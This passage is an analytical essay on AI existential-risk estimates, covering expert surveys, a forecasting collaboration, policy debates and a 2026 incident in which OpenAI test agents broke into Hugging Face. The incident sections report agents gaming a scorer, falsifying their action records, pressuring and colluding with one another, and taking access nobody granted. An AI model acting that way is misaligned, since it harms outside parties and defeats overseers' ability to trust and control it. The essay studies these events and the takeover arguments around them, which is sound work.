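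Another survey, described in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021), gave lower figures. It went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. One of the people who ran it reported in a comment on Bensinger's post that the mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23% and the median 10%. The survey's definition included people misusing AI, which should have made its figures higher than Bensinger's.

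MIRI's staff were only about 2% of the respondents who named an employer in the earlier survey, but removing them from Bensinger's survey still leaves a gap of 12 percentage points between the means. Bensinger pointed to the answer format as another possible cause. He let people write any number, while Clarke and colleagues had offered a list of percentages that started at 0.0001%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Respondents may have taken this list as a hint that low answers were normal.

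Bensinger's own wording caused problems too. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but added that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer was more like 15%. Others were unsure how large a loss counted as "drastic". Bensinger would call the loss of 10% of humanity's potential an existential catastrophe, whereas Toby Ord reserves the term for cases where most of it is lost. The threshold hardly matters for people like Yudkowsky, who expect a failure to destroy nearly everything, but it matters a lot for someone who expects a mediocre future.

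Bensinger had expected more worry, predicting that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to his first question. Among the safety and strategy researchers who named one of those employers, 11 of 19 (58%) did. Bensinger worked in the field and still misjudged his colleagues by that much, so outsiders should be careful about saying what alignment researchers believe.

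### Researchers who work on AI in general

Machine learning researchers who do not specialise in AI's dangers give lower estimates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for the probability that AI would, within 100 years, cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 14.4% and the median 5%. The mean is this far above the median when a minority gives very high answers. For example, if nine people say 5% and a tenth says 99%, the mean is also 14.4% and the median 5%.

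AI Impacts gave different respondents different wordings of the question. When it dropped the 100-year limit, the median was still 5%. When it asked instead about the same outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Mentioning loss of control probably made one route to disaster easier to imagine. A change from 5% to 10% between two surveys with different wordings therefore need not mean that anyone has become more worried.

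These surveys also had low response rates. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 conference authors and 738 replied, a rate of 17%, which is less than half of Bensinger's. Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012–2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which people in the philosophy of AI and similar speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%.

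Many machine-learning authors have spent little time on arguments about superintelligence, though they know more than most people about how AI systems work. Alignment researchers have studied those arguments, but many chose their career because they already found them convincing. A survey cannot separate the effect of knowledge on people's estimates from the effect of who enters the field. To separate them, somebody would have to bring worried and unworried people together and see whether they changed their minds.

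### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, first tried a structured debate in a 2022 tournament. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Some readers thought the superforecasters had never properly understood the arguments, while others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

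In April and May 2023, FRI therefore ran a smaller and more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI found them through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through other contacts.

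The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, usually with a moderator. On each call they had to summarise the other person's view and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

FRI defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in reasonable comfort would therefore not count. The table gives each group's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

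| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians, expressed as odds, differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

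By the end of the project, each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group would have, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement. The sceptics thought that a catastrophe would require many things to go wrong quickly, that killing everyone is very hard, and that arguments about AI risk were mostly theoretical. The concerned participants thought that avoiding catastrophe would require many things to go right, that alignment was an unsolved technical problem, and that companies had strong reasons to be careless. As with Carlsmith's premises and the survival stories, each group took a different outcome as the default and asked what it would take to prevent it.

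Part of the disagreement came from the narrow definition. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's was 32%. The concerned group's odds were still nearly fifty times the sceptics'.

### The search for a decisive question

Moderators and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them yes-or-no questions about whether something would happen by 2030. The event in a good crux has to be reasonably likely and change people's minds. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would give after a yes and after a no, weighted by the chance of each answer.

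Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and says this would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%. By FRI's measure, this question would be one of the better ones for the concerned group, although neither answer would change Alice's estimate very much.

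The table shows median answers to some of the questions that FRI tested. The last two columns give each group's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe if the event happens.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
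| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |

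The question about METR, then called ARC Evals, had the most potential to narrow the disagreement between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The effect is so small partly because a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any news that would raise it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Anyone who expected to become much more worried by 2030 would have to be more worried now. The sceptics could change their minds a great deal, but only if something happened that they considered very unlikely.

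The effect of a surprise is also harder to see in percentage points. The groups' median estimates would be 25% and 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, and about 23% and 0.1% if it did not. The gap in percentage points is slightly larger in the first case, but the groups' odds would differ by a factor of 33 instead of nearly 300, mainly because the sceptics' estimate would be ten times as high.

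Several topics that people often argue about were useless as cruxes. Knowing whether American economic growth would average 4% or more until 2030, or whether the US government would require tests before companies release AI systems, did not change the median estimate in either group. Both groups thought these events could happen for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most if other superforecasters became worried, and the concerned group would learn most if alignment researchers became less worried. The median sceptic would not react at all to alignment researchers changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. If so, people trust evidence more when it has convinced somebody who reasons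 as they do, which makes it hard for one side to persuade the other with its discoveries.

The conditional estimates are not very reliable. FRI asked the concerned participants twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents before 2030. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The second figure was lower than their ordinary estimate, perhaps because they reasoned that early disasters would frighten governments into acting. One participant gave 90% and another 6%, so even people on the same side disagreed about what such incidents would mean. With only eleven people in each group, FRI could not reliably rank most of the questions.

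In 2025, the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

### The next few years and the next thousand

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the near future but disagreed about extinction. There was less near-term agreement in the follow-up, where the sceptical and concerned groups' forecasts for 2030 were far apart on several questions. But both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people at cognitive tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

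The two groups disagreed about what would follow. FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics thought that physical tasks would hold AI back, that some work would always need people, or that society would react to dangers in time.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in life satisfaction. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause at least one of them at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this agreement. The odds implied by the two answers differ by a factor of only 1.6, so most of the dispute about this century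 may be about timing. But the thousand-year question also covers more outcomes, and people could recover from a collapse in life satisfaction, unlike extinction. The 30% therefore does not mean that the sceptics expect an eventual catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky describes.

Some of the tournament's short-term forecasts can now be checked. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred. That page is a secondary account, but the Olympiad result is consistent with it. Both groups expected slower progress than there has been, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, were further off.

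These misses mainly weaken the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for dangerous systems, since AI may be progressing faster than they expected. The results do not test the sceptics' belief that killing everyone is extremely difficult, which does not depend on how quickly AI learns mathematics.

In the follow-up, the sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%. Christiano's account of the advances in October 2026 suggests that AI has already done this, which would make the sceptics' forecast slightly more accurate. Neither group thought the answer would tell them much about the likelihood of catastrophe.

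Two of the concerned group's most informative questions remain open. One was whether at least three of Christiano, Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates. Christiano has become more worried, and Soares is still nearly certain of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Unless one of them changes his mind, Nanda, Ngo and Shah would all have to halve their estimates. If fewer than three of the five say by 2030 that they have done so, the concerned group's median estimate would rise to 32%.

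The other was the question about METR. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained access that nobody had given them, but this meets only part of the condition. An evaluator would also have to conclude that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The sceptics gave that a 1% chance by the end of 2030. If it happens, the concerned group will have been right about something the sceptics thought very unlikely, though by their own account the sceptics would still be far from agreeing with the group.

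### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded from results like these that governments should not rely on such estimates at all. They do not object to researchers making the estimates, but they argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by forbidding companies to publish their AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and none of them works for extinction from AI.

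Forecasters have no good reference class, or set of similar past events, for superintelligence. Car insurers, by contrast, have records of millions of drivers, and their estimates may shift by a fifth or so if they choose a different set of records. People have tried comparing superintelligence to the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn from either whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. FRI's participants also had trouble finding a good comparison. The concerned group thought of large mammals dying out after humans arrived, while the sceptics thought of how slowly the world usually changes.

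Failing that, a forecaster can use a tested theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can work out how often large ones strike from how often small ones do, and use physics to estimate the damage each size would cause. For AI, the outcome depends on technical discoveries and political decisions that no such theory covers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record of predicting elections need not mean skill at predicting an event as unusual as extinction from AI, and that ordinary track records can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong only about the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%. The usual logarithmic scoring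 rule deducts an average of about 0.0025 points for each of those events, or 0.000025 points per forecast overall. Luck affects the scores far more than that, so it takes about a hundred million forecasts to be confident which forecaster is better, or about a trillion with another common rule, the Brier score.

This calculation is correct, but it applies only to small exaggerations of very small risks. If a forecaster habitually gave 20% to events that almost never happen, 30 such forecasts without a single event would be good reason to distrust him, because there would be only about a 0.1% chance of that if the 20% were right. The calculation therefore supports doubts about whether the sceptics' risk is 0.1% or one in a million. It has little bearing on the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, which is about large probabilities. Their estimates are hard to test mainly because no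 set of past events resembles the one they are predicting.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high P(doom) can show loyalty to a group. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives forecasters a reason to guess high, because it infinitely penalizes a 0% forecast for an event that happens. If governments must use such numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that they use trained forecasters' estimates rather than AI experts'. The Olympiad forecast makes that preference harder to defend on questions about AI.

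Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of milestones, such as AI's performance on a test or its effect on employment, because people can make many of them and check the results, but they see a problem with how the milestones are defined. In 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, a measure they thought gave policymakers very little information.

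Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and does not require a record of similar events. But they did not claim that probabilities require such a record. They write that they don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and that they object to these estimates because so little evidence supports them.

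Aryeh Englander's reply on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, AI Snake Oil, is harder to answer. He agreed that the forecasts were unreliable, but pointed out that the risk could be higher than forecast as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know what would increase it. Englander accepted their advice that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, and asked that the policies also do some good if the danger is large. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is reasonable for most laws, but it is a political judgement about who should bear the risk of a mistake, and the lack of good forecasts does not settle it.

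Another commenter argued that AI risk has no natural baseline, which is a problem for every estimate in this debate. To know how much a policy would change the risk, a government needs an estimate of what would happen without it. For an asteroid, the baseline is the risk if nobody tries to deflect it, but companies that want useful AI products always make some effort to control them. Christiano met the same difficulty when he estimated the risk in a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover.

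In a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, a doctoral student proposed that before arguing about P(doom), people should work out how high it would have to be to justify a particular policy. Suppose safety tests would cut the risk by a tenth, and people consider their cost as bad as a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The tests are then worth having if the risk is above 5%. Yudkowsky, Christiano and most of FRI's concerned group would support them without having to agree on a number, while the sceptics would want cheaper tests.

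If a worldwide ban would remove nine tenths of the risk but be as bad as a 30% chance of catastrophe, it would be worthwhile only at a risk above 33%. Someone who put the risk at 95% would support it, and someone who put it at 22% would not. Imprecise estimates are therefore good enough for the first decision but not for this one. One of FRI's sceptics thought that even the gap between the two groups should not affect policy, because 1% and 25% chances of AI killing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high".

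## How both sides read the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

For years the two sides had argued from analogies to evolution, chess and nuclear reactors. In July 2026 they had a real event to interpret, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers.

### What the agents were after

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can break into a program through one particular flaw. To prove it has done so, the agent submits a code that it is supposed to get only that way. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. Many of these agents began looking for ways to cheat and found one another while doing so.

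OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened next. Two came from METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

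According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents took about four hours to find a way to produce the right code for any task. Submitting those codes would apparently have been enough to pass, but the agents carried on because they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and disqualify them if they had not used the intended flaw. They spent the following days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

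The first accounts gave a different motive. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the intruder "wasn't trying to break things". An agent that steals an answer may still be trying to solve its task, but many of these agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, so they were pursuing only the score. Researchers call this reward-seeking, meaning behaviour aimed at a high score rather than at the task's intended purpose.

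Reward-seeking explains what the group did better than it explains what every member did. Some agents agreed to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Sometimes another agent had pressed them to take that risk, arguing that they had already seen the code illegitimately and so had no score left to lose. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

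The investigators also clarified reports that many agents tried to hide what they had done. At least 20% of the agents examined showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small, successful tests of doing so. Whenever an agent gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". As an example of the worst cases, he gives a harmful code change with a misleading description.

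OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, as reported in CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

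OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The outside researchers could not check this because their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI also asked them to look only at 7–13 July, as Fortune (2026) notes. They accepted no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they point it out.

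### Christiano's reading and Yudkowsky's

Christiano discussed the incident in his November lectures. According to Wiblin's summary, which he and Christiano published with the transcript, the agents followed "almost the same arc an AI takeover attempt would", but did not escalate to treating people as obstacles to overcome or to wanting to take over completely.

Christiano thinks that present training methods produce models that try to get high scores. Such a model can get a high score by controlling whatever does the scoring. People would normally notice this and reverse it, so a model trying to keep its score would have a reason to stop them, even if the only way was to disable the company and then the authorities that came to the company's aid. The July agents took only the first of these steps, eventually gaining control of the computers that ran their evaluation.

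Christiano told Patel in an interview that humanity might find it hard to recover from a similar incident involving a much stronger model, which he called "GPT-10", according to a paraphrase by the blogger thezvi. Thezvi considers this a crux for many people, because less worried people doubt that such an incident would escalate. Thezvi also lists ways it could end well. For example, the AI might stop seeking more control once it got its reward, or decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice in time to undo the damage.

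Yudkowsky and colleagues included the incident in their September review of the year since the book came out. They describe agents that chose leaders, pressured one another, made sacrifices for the group and investigated their own mortality. Much of this matches what METR and Redwood found, but the review covers several episodes from May onwards, most of which the investigators did not examine.

Soares connected such incidents to the book's argument more directly. In an August interview, published by Exame as *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), he said that training an AI on hundreds of millions of hard problems teaches it whatever helps to solve them, including cheating and accumulating resources. Exame reports that he sees signs of this in recent cases of models escaping from tests and attacking real systems. He added that today's AIs are safe only because they would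 fail if they tried to destroy humanity. He compared the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans, which make the laboratory safer but do not make the potion of immortality work.

Christiano and Soares both think that training for success produces behaviour nobody asked for, and that the same behaviour would be far more dangerous in a stronger system. They disagree about what developers can do before such systems arrive. Soares has given up on solving alignment in time and wants the United States and China to monitor advanced chips as they would monitor nuclear material. Christiano still expects repairs to help for a few more generations of models.

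### Reasons for a milder conclusion

Scott Alexander thinks the incident shows a misaligned AI going rogue, but he lists mitigating factors in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*: hacking is a natural thing to try in a cybersecurity test, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual guardrails, and it may have set up the test environment badly. These factors make the incident a poor guide to how often a public chatbot would behave this way. They matter less for Christiano's argument, which is about the goals models pursue when they have the ability and the opportunity.

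Others took comfort from how little harm the agents did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, also from July, Alexander answers the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he takes to be reasoning this way. He compares the reasoning to that of a patient who learns he has early-stage cancer and is reassured because the first symptom is only a mild cough. The comparison works if the danger grows with the agents' ability, as cancer grows with time, but someone who doubts that more capable agents would attempt anything worse has less reason to accept it.

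Gary Marcus sees no credible scenario in which AI causes human extinction in the near term. He was not commenting on the incident, but it is compatible with his view, because breaking into a company's computers is far easier than killing everyone and the agents did not try to hurt anybody. In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book for lacking evidence. The incident provides some evidence for the claim that AI systems will pursue unintended goals and seize useful resources, but almost none for the claim that people could not fight back.

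In their debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed how much weight to give the good behaviour of most current systems. The ExploitGym figures show why this is difficult. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% joined the message board. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly took part. Many of the other agents may have behaved well only because they never came across the board.

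The 90% also comes from an unrepresentative group of agents, since those that found the board had usually received an impossible task and gone looking for a way to cheat. To learn how a typical agent would behave, researchers would have to show the board to agents with ordinary tasks and count how many joined.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues that incidents like this can lower the risk because society reacts to them. Suppose an incident leads someone to raise their estimate from 22% to 25%, but also prompts precautions that remove a fifth of the danger. Their estimate then falls to 20%, lower than before the incident, even though they now think AI is harder to control.

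Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused training in response to the incident. He called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Alexander calculated from one of Kokotajlo's posts that the letter had raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a single-digit number of percentage points.

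It is less clear how much of this the incident caused. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that the hack was not yet a huge story in mid-August, and that the later alarm merged with existing anger about data centres. OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving since May and the company did not stop them, which is evidence against Smith's argument. The reaction came once outsiders had been harmed.

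Smith's mechanism also requires further incidents that people survive and notice. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Alexander expects a real superintelligence to avoid giving people suitable warnings.

### How far the evidence should move an estimate

Suppose the incident was twice as likely to happen if an AI takeover is coming as if it is not. Bayes' rule then doubles everyone's odds. Christiano's 22% from 2023 becomes 36%, and Soares's 95% becomes 97.4%. (The two numbers refer to different events, but the arithmetic is the same.) The two estimates remain 67-fold apart in odds, although the gap between them shrinks from 73 percentage points to 61, which could be mistaken for progress towards agreement.

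The table shows the effect of weaker and stronger evidence, including on someone who starts at 1%.

| Estimate before | Evidence 1.2 times as likely if takeover is coming | 2 times as likely | 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| 22% | 25% | 36% | 74% |
| 95% | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.5% |

A likelihood ratio of two is probably too high for either Yudkowsky or Christiano, because both expected reward-seeking before it happened. Christiano had long warned of it in theory, and according to the blogger cipher, Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes an earlier OpenAI model, o1, hacking a computer system. If a researcher thought such an incident had an 80% chance of happening in a world heading for takeover and a 70% chance in a world that would avoid it, the ratio would be 1.14, and a 22% estimate of takeover would rise to 24%.

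Alexander drew this conclusion in July. He called the incident the most predictable thing in the world and found it hard to understand people who changed their minds because of it. He added that Yudkowsky, when asked about such events, usually answers that he has imagined them too often to be affected. Alexander was paraphrasing, and Yudkowsky did not say this about the Hugging Face incident.

Alexander wrote before the METR and Redwood report came out. Some of its details surprised even people who were already worried. Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had created several others. Instead she found 1,200 separate agents forming large teams. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), thezvi wrote that the findings matched old predictions on more levels at once than he had considered. He thought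 LessWrong readers would have dismissed the events as too neat if someone had posted them as fiction.

A careful observer would therefore assess each detail separately. Suppose cooperation among hundreds of agents was 1.5 times as likely if a takeover is coming as if one is not, and the near absence of attempts to deceive people was only 0.8 times as likely. If neither detail affects the probability of the other, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which raises 22% to 25%. These ratios are invented, but the example shows that some of the evidence is reassuring, though only mildly, because the agents believed their obstacle was an automated scorer and so had little reason to deceive people.

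The incident should have changed the minds of people who did not expect it much more than those of people who did. The economist Joshua Gans had been an optimist who argued against slowing AI down until there was evidence of real harm. After reading the investigators' report, he wrote in *It's worse* (Gans, 2026) that the time to act had come. If someone like him had thought such an incident 50% likely in a dangerous world and 5% likely in a safe one, an estimate of 1% would rise to about 9%. The incident can therefore bring sceptics much closer to Christiano's view while barely changing the gap between his and Yudkowsky's.

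### What would separate their views

The investigators could not establish how far the agents would have gone. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for longer independent investigations to answer that and other questions, such as whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

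Experimenters could partly test how far agents would go by credibly telling some of them that their scores were safe, then watching whether they gave up the access they had gained. If they did, one of thezvi's milder endings would look more likely. The July records do not settle this, because although activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after revealing little about the scorer, many agents' runs had also ended by then.

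Such an experiment would mainly test whether reward-seeking can lead to takeover, and Yudkowsky and Christiano both think it could. They disagree more about what causes the behaviour. If OpenAI found that the training runs caused it, and a model trained without them didn't behave this way, the behaviour would look like a fault that engineers can remove, as Christiano hopes. If it came back under quite different training, that would support Soares's claim that training on hard problems tends to teach it.

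The results of the repairs would also be informative if outsiders measured them with tests the company had not trained against. If recorded cheating fell but outsiders still found as much as before, the repairs would only have hidden it, as Yudkowsky expects. A real improvement would support Christiano's view, but only slightly, because Yudkowsky also expects many safeguards to work until systems become much more capable.

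If each new generation of models had an 80% chance of passing such tests under Christiano's view and a 65% chance under Yudkowsky's, one success would multiply the odds in favour of Christiano's view by 1.23, and five in a row would multiply them by 2.8. One failure would multiply the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view by 1.75. But five successes might come too late to be useful, since Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year.

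The two missing escalations would be the most important to observe. The July agents also did not win people's trust and later betray it, which is the warning sign Christiano named in 2019. If such behaviour first appears in a system too weak to do lasting damage, and researchers can correct it there and in the next few stronger models, Christiano will have been right that people can learn what they need from failures in time. Yudkowsky could still be right even if this happens, because he expects the corrections to fail later, in a system strong enough to kill everyone.
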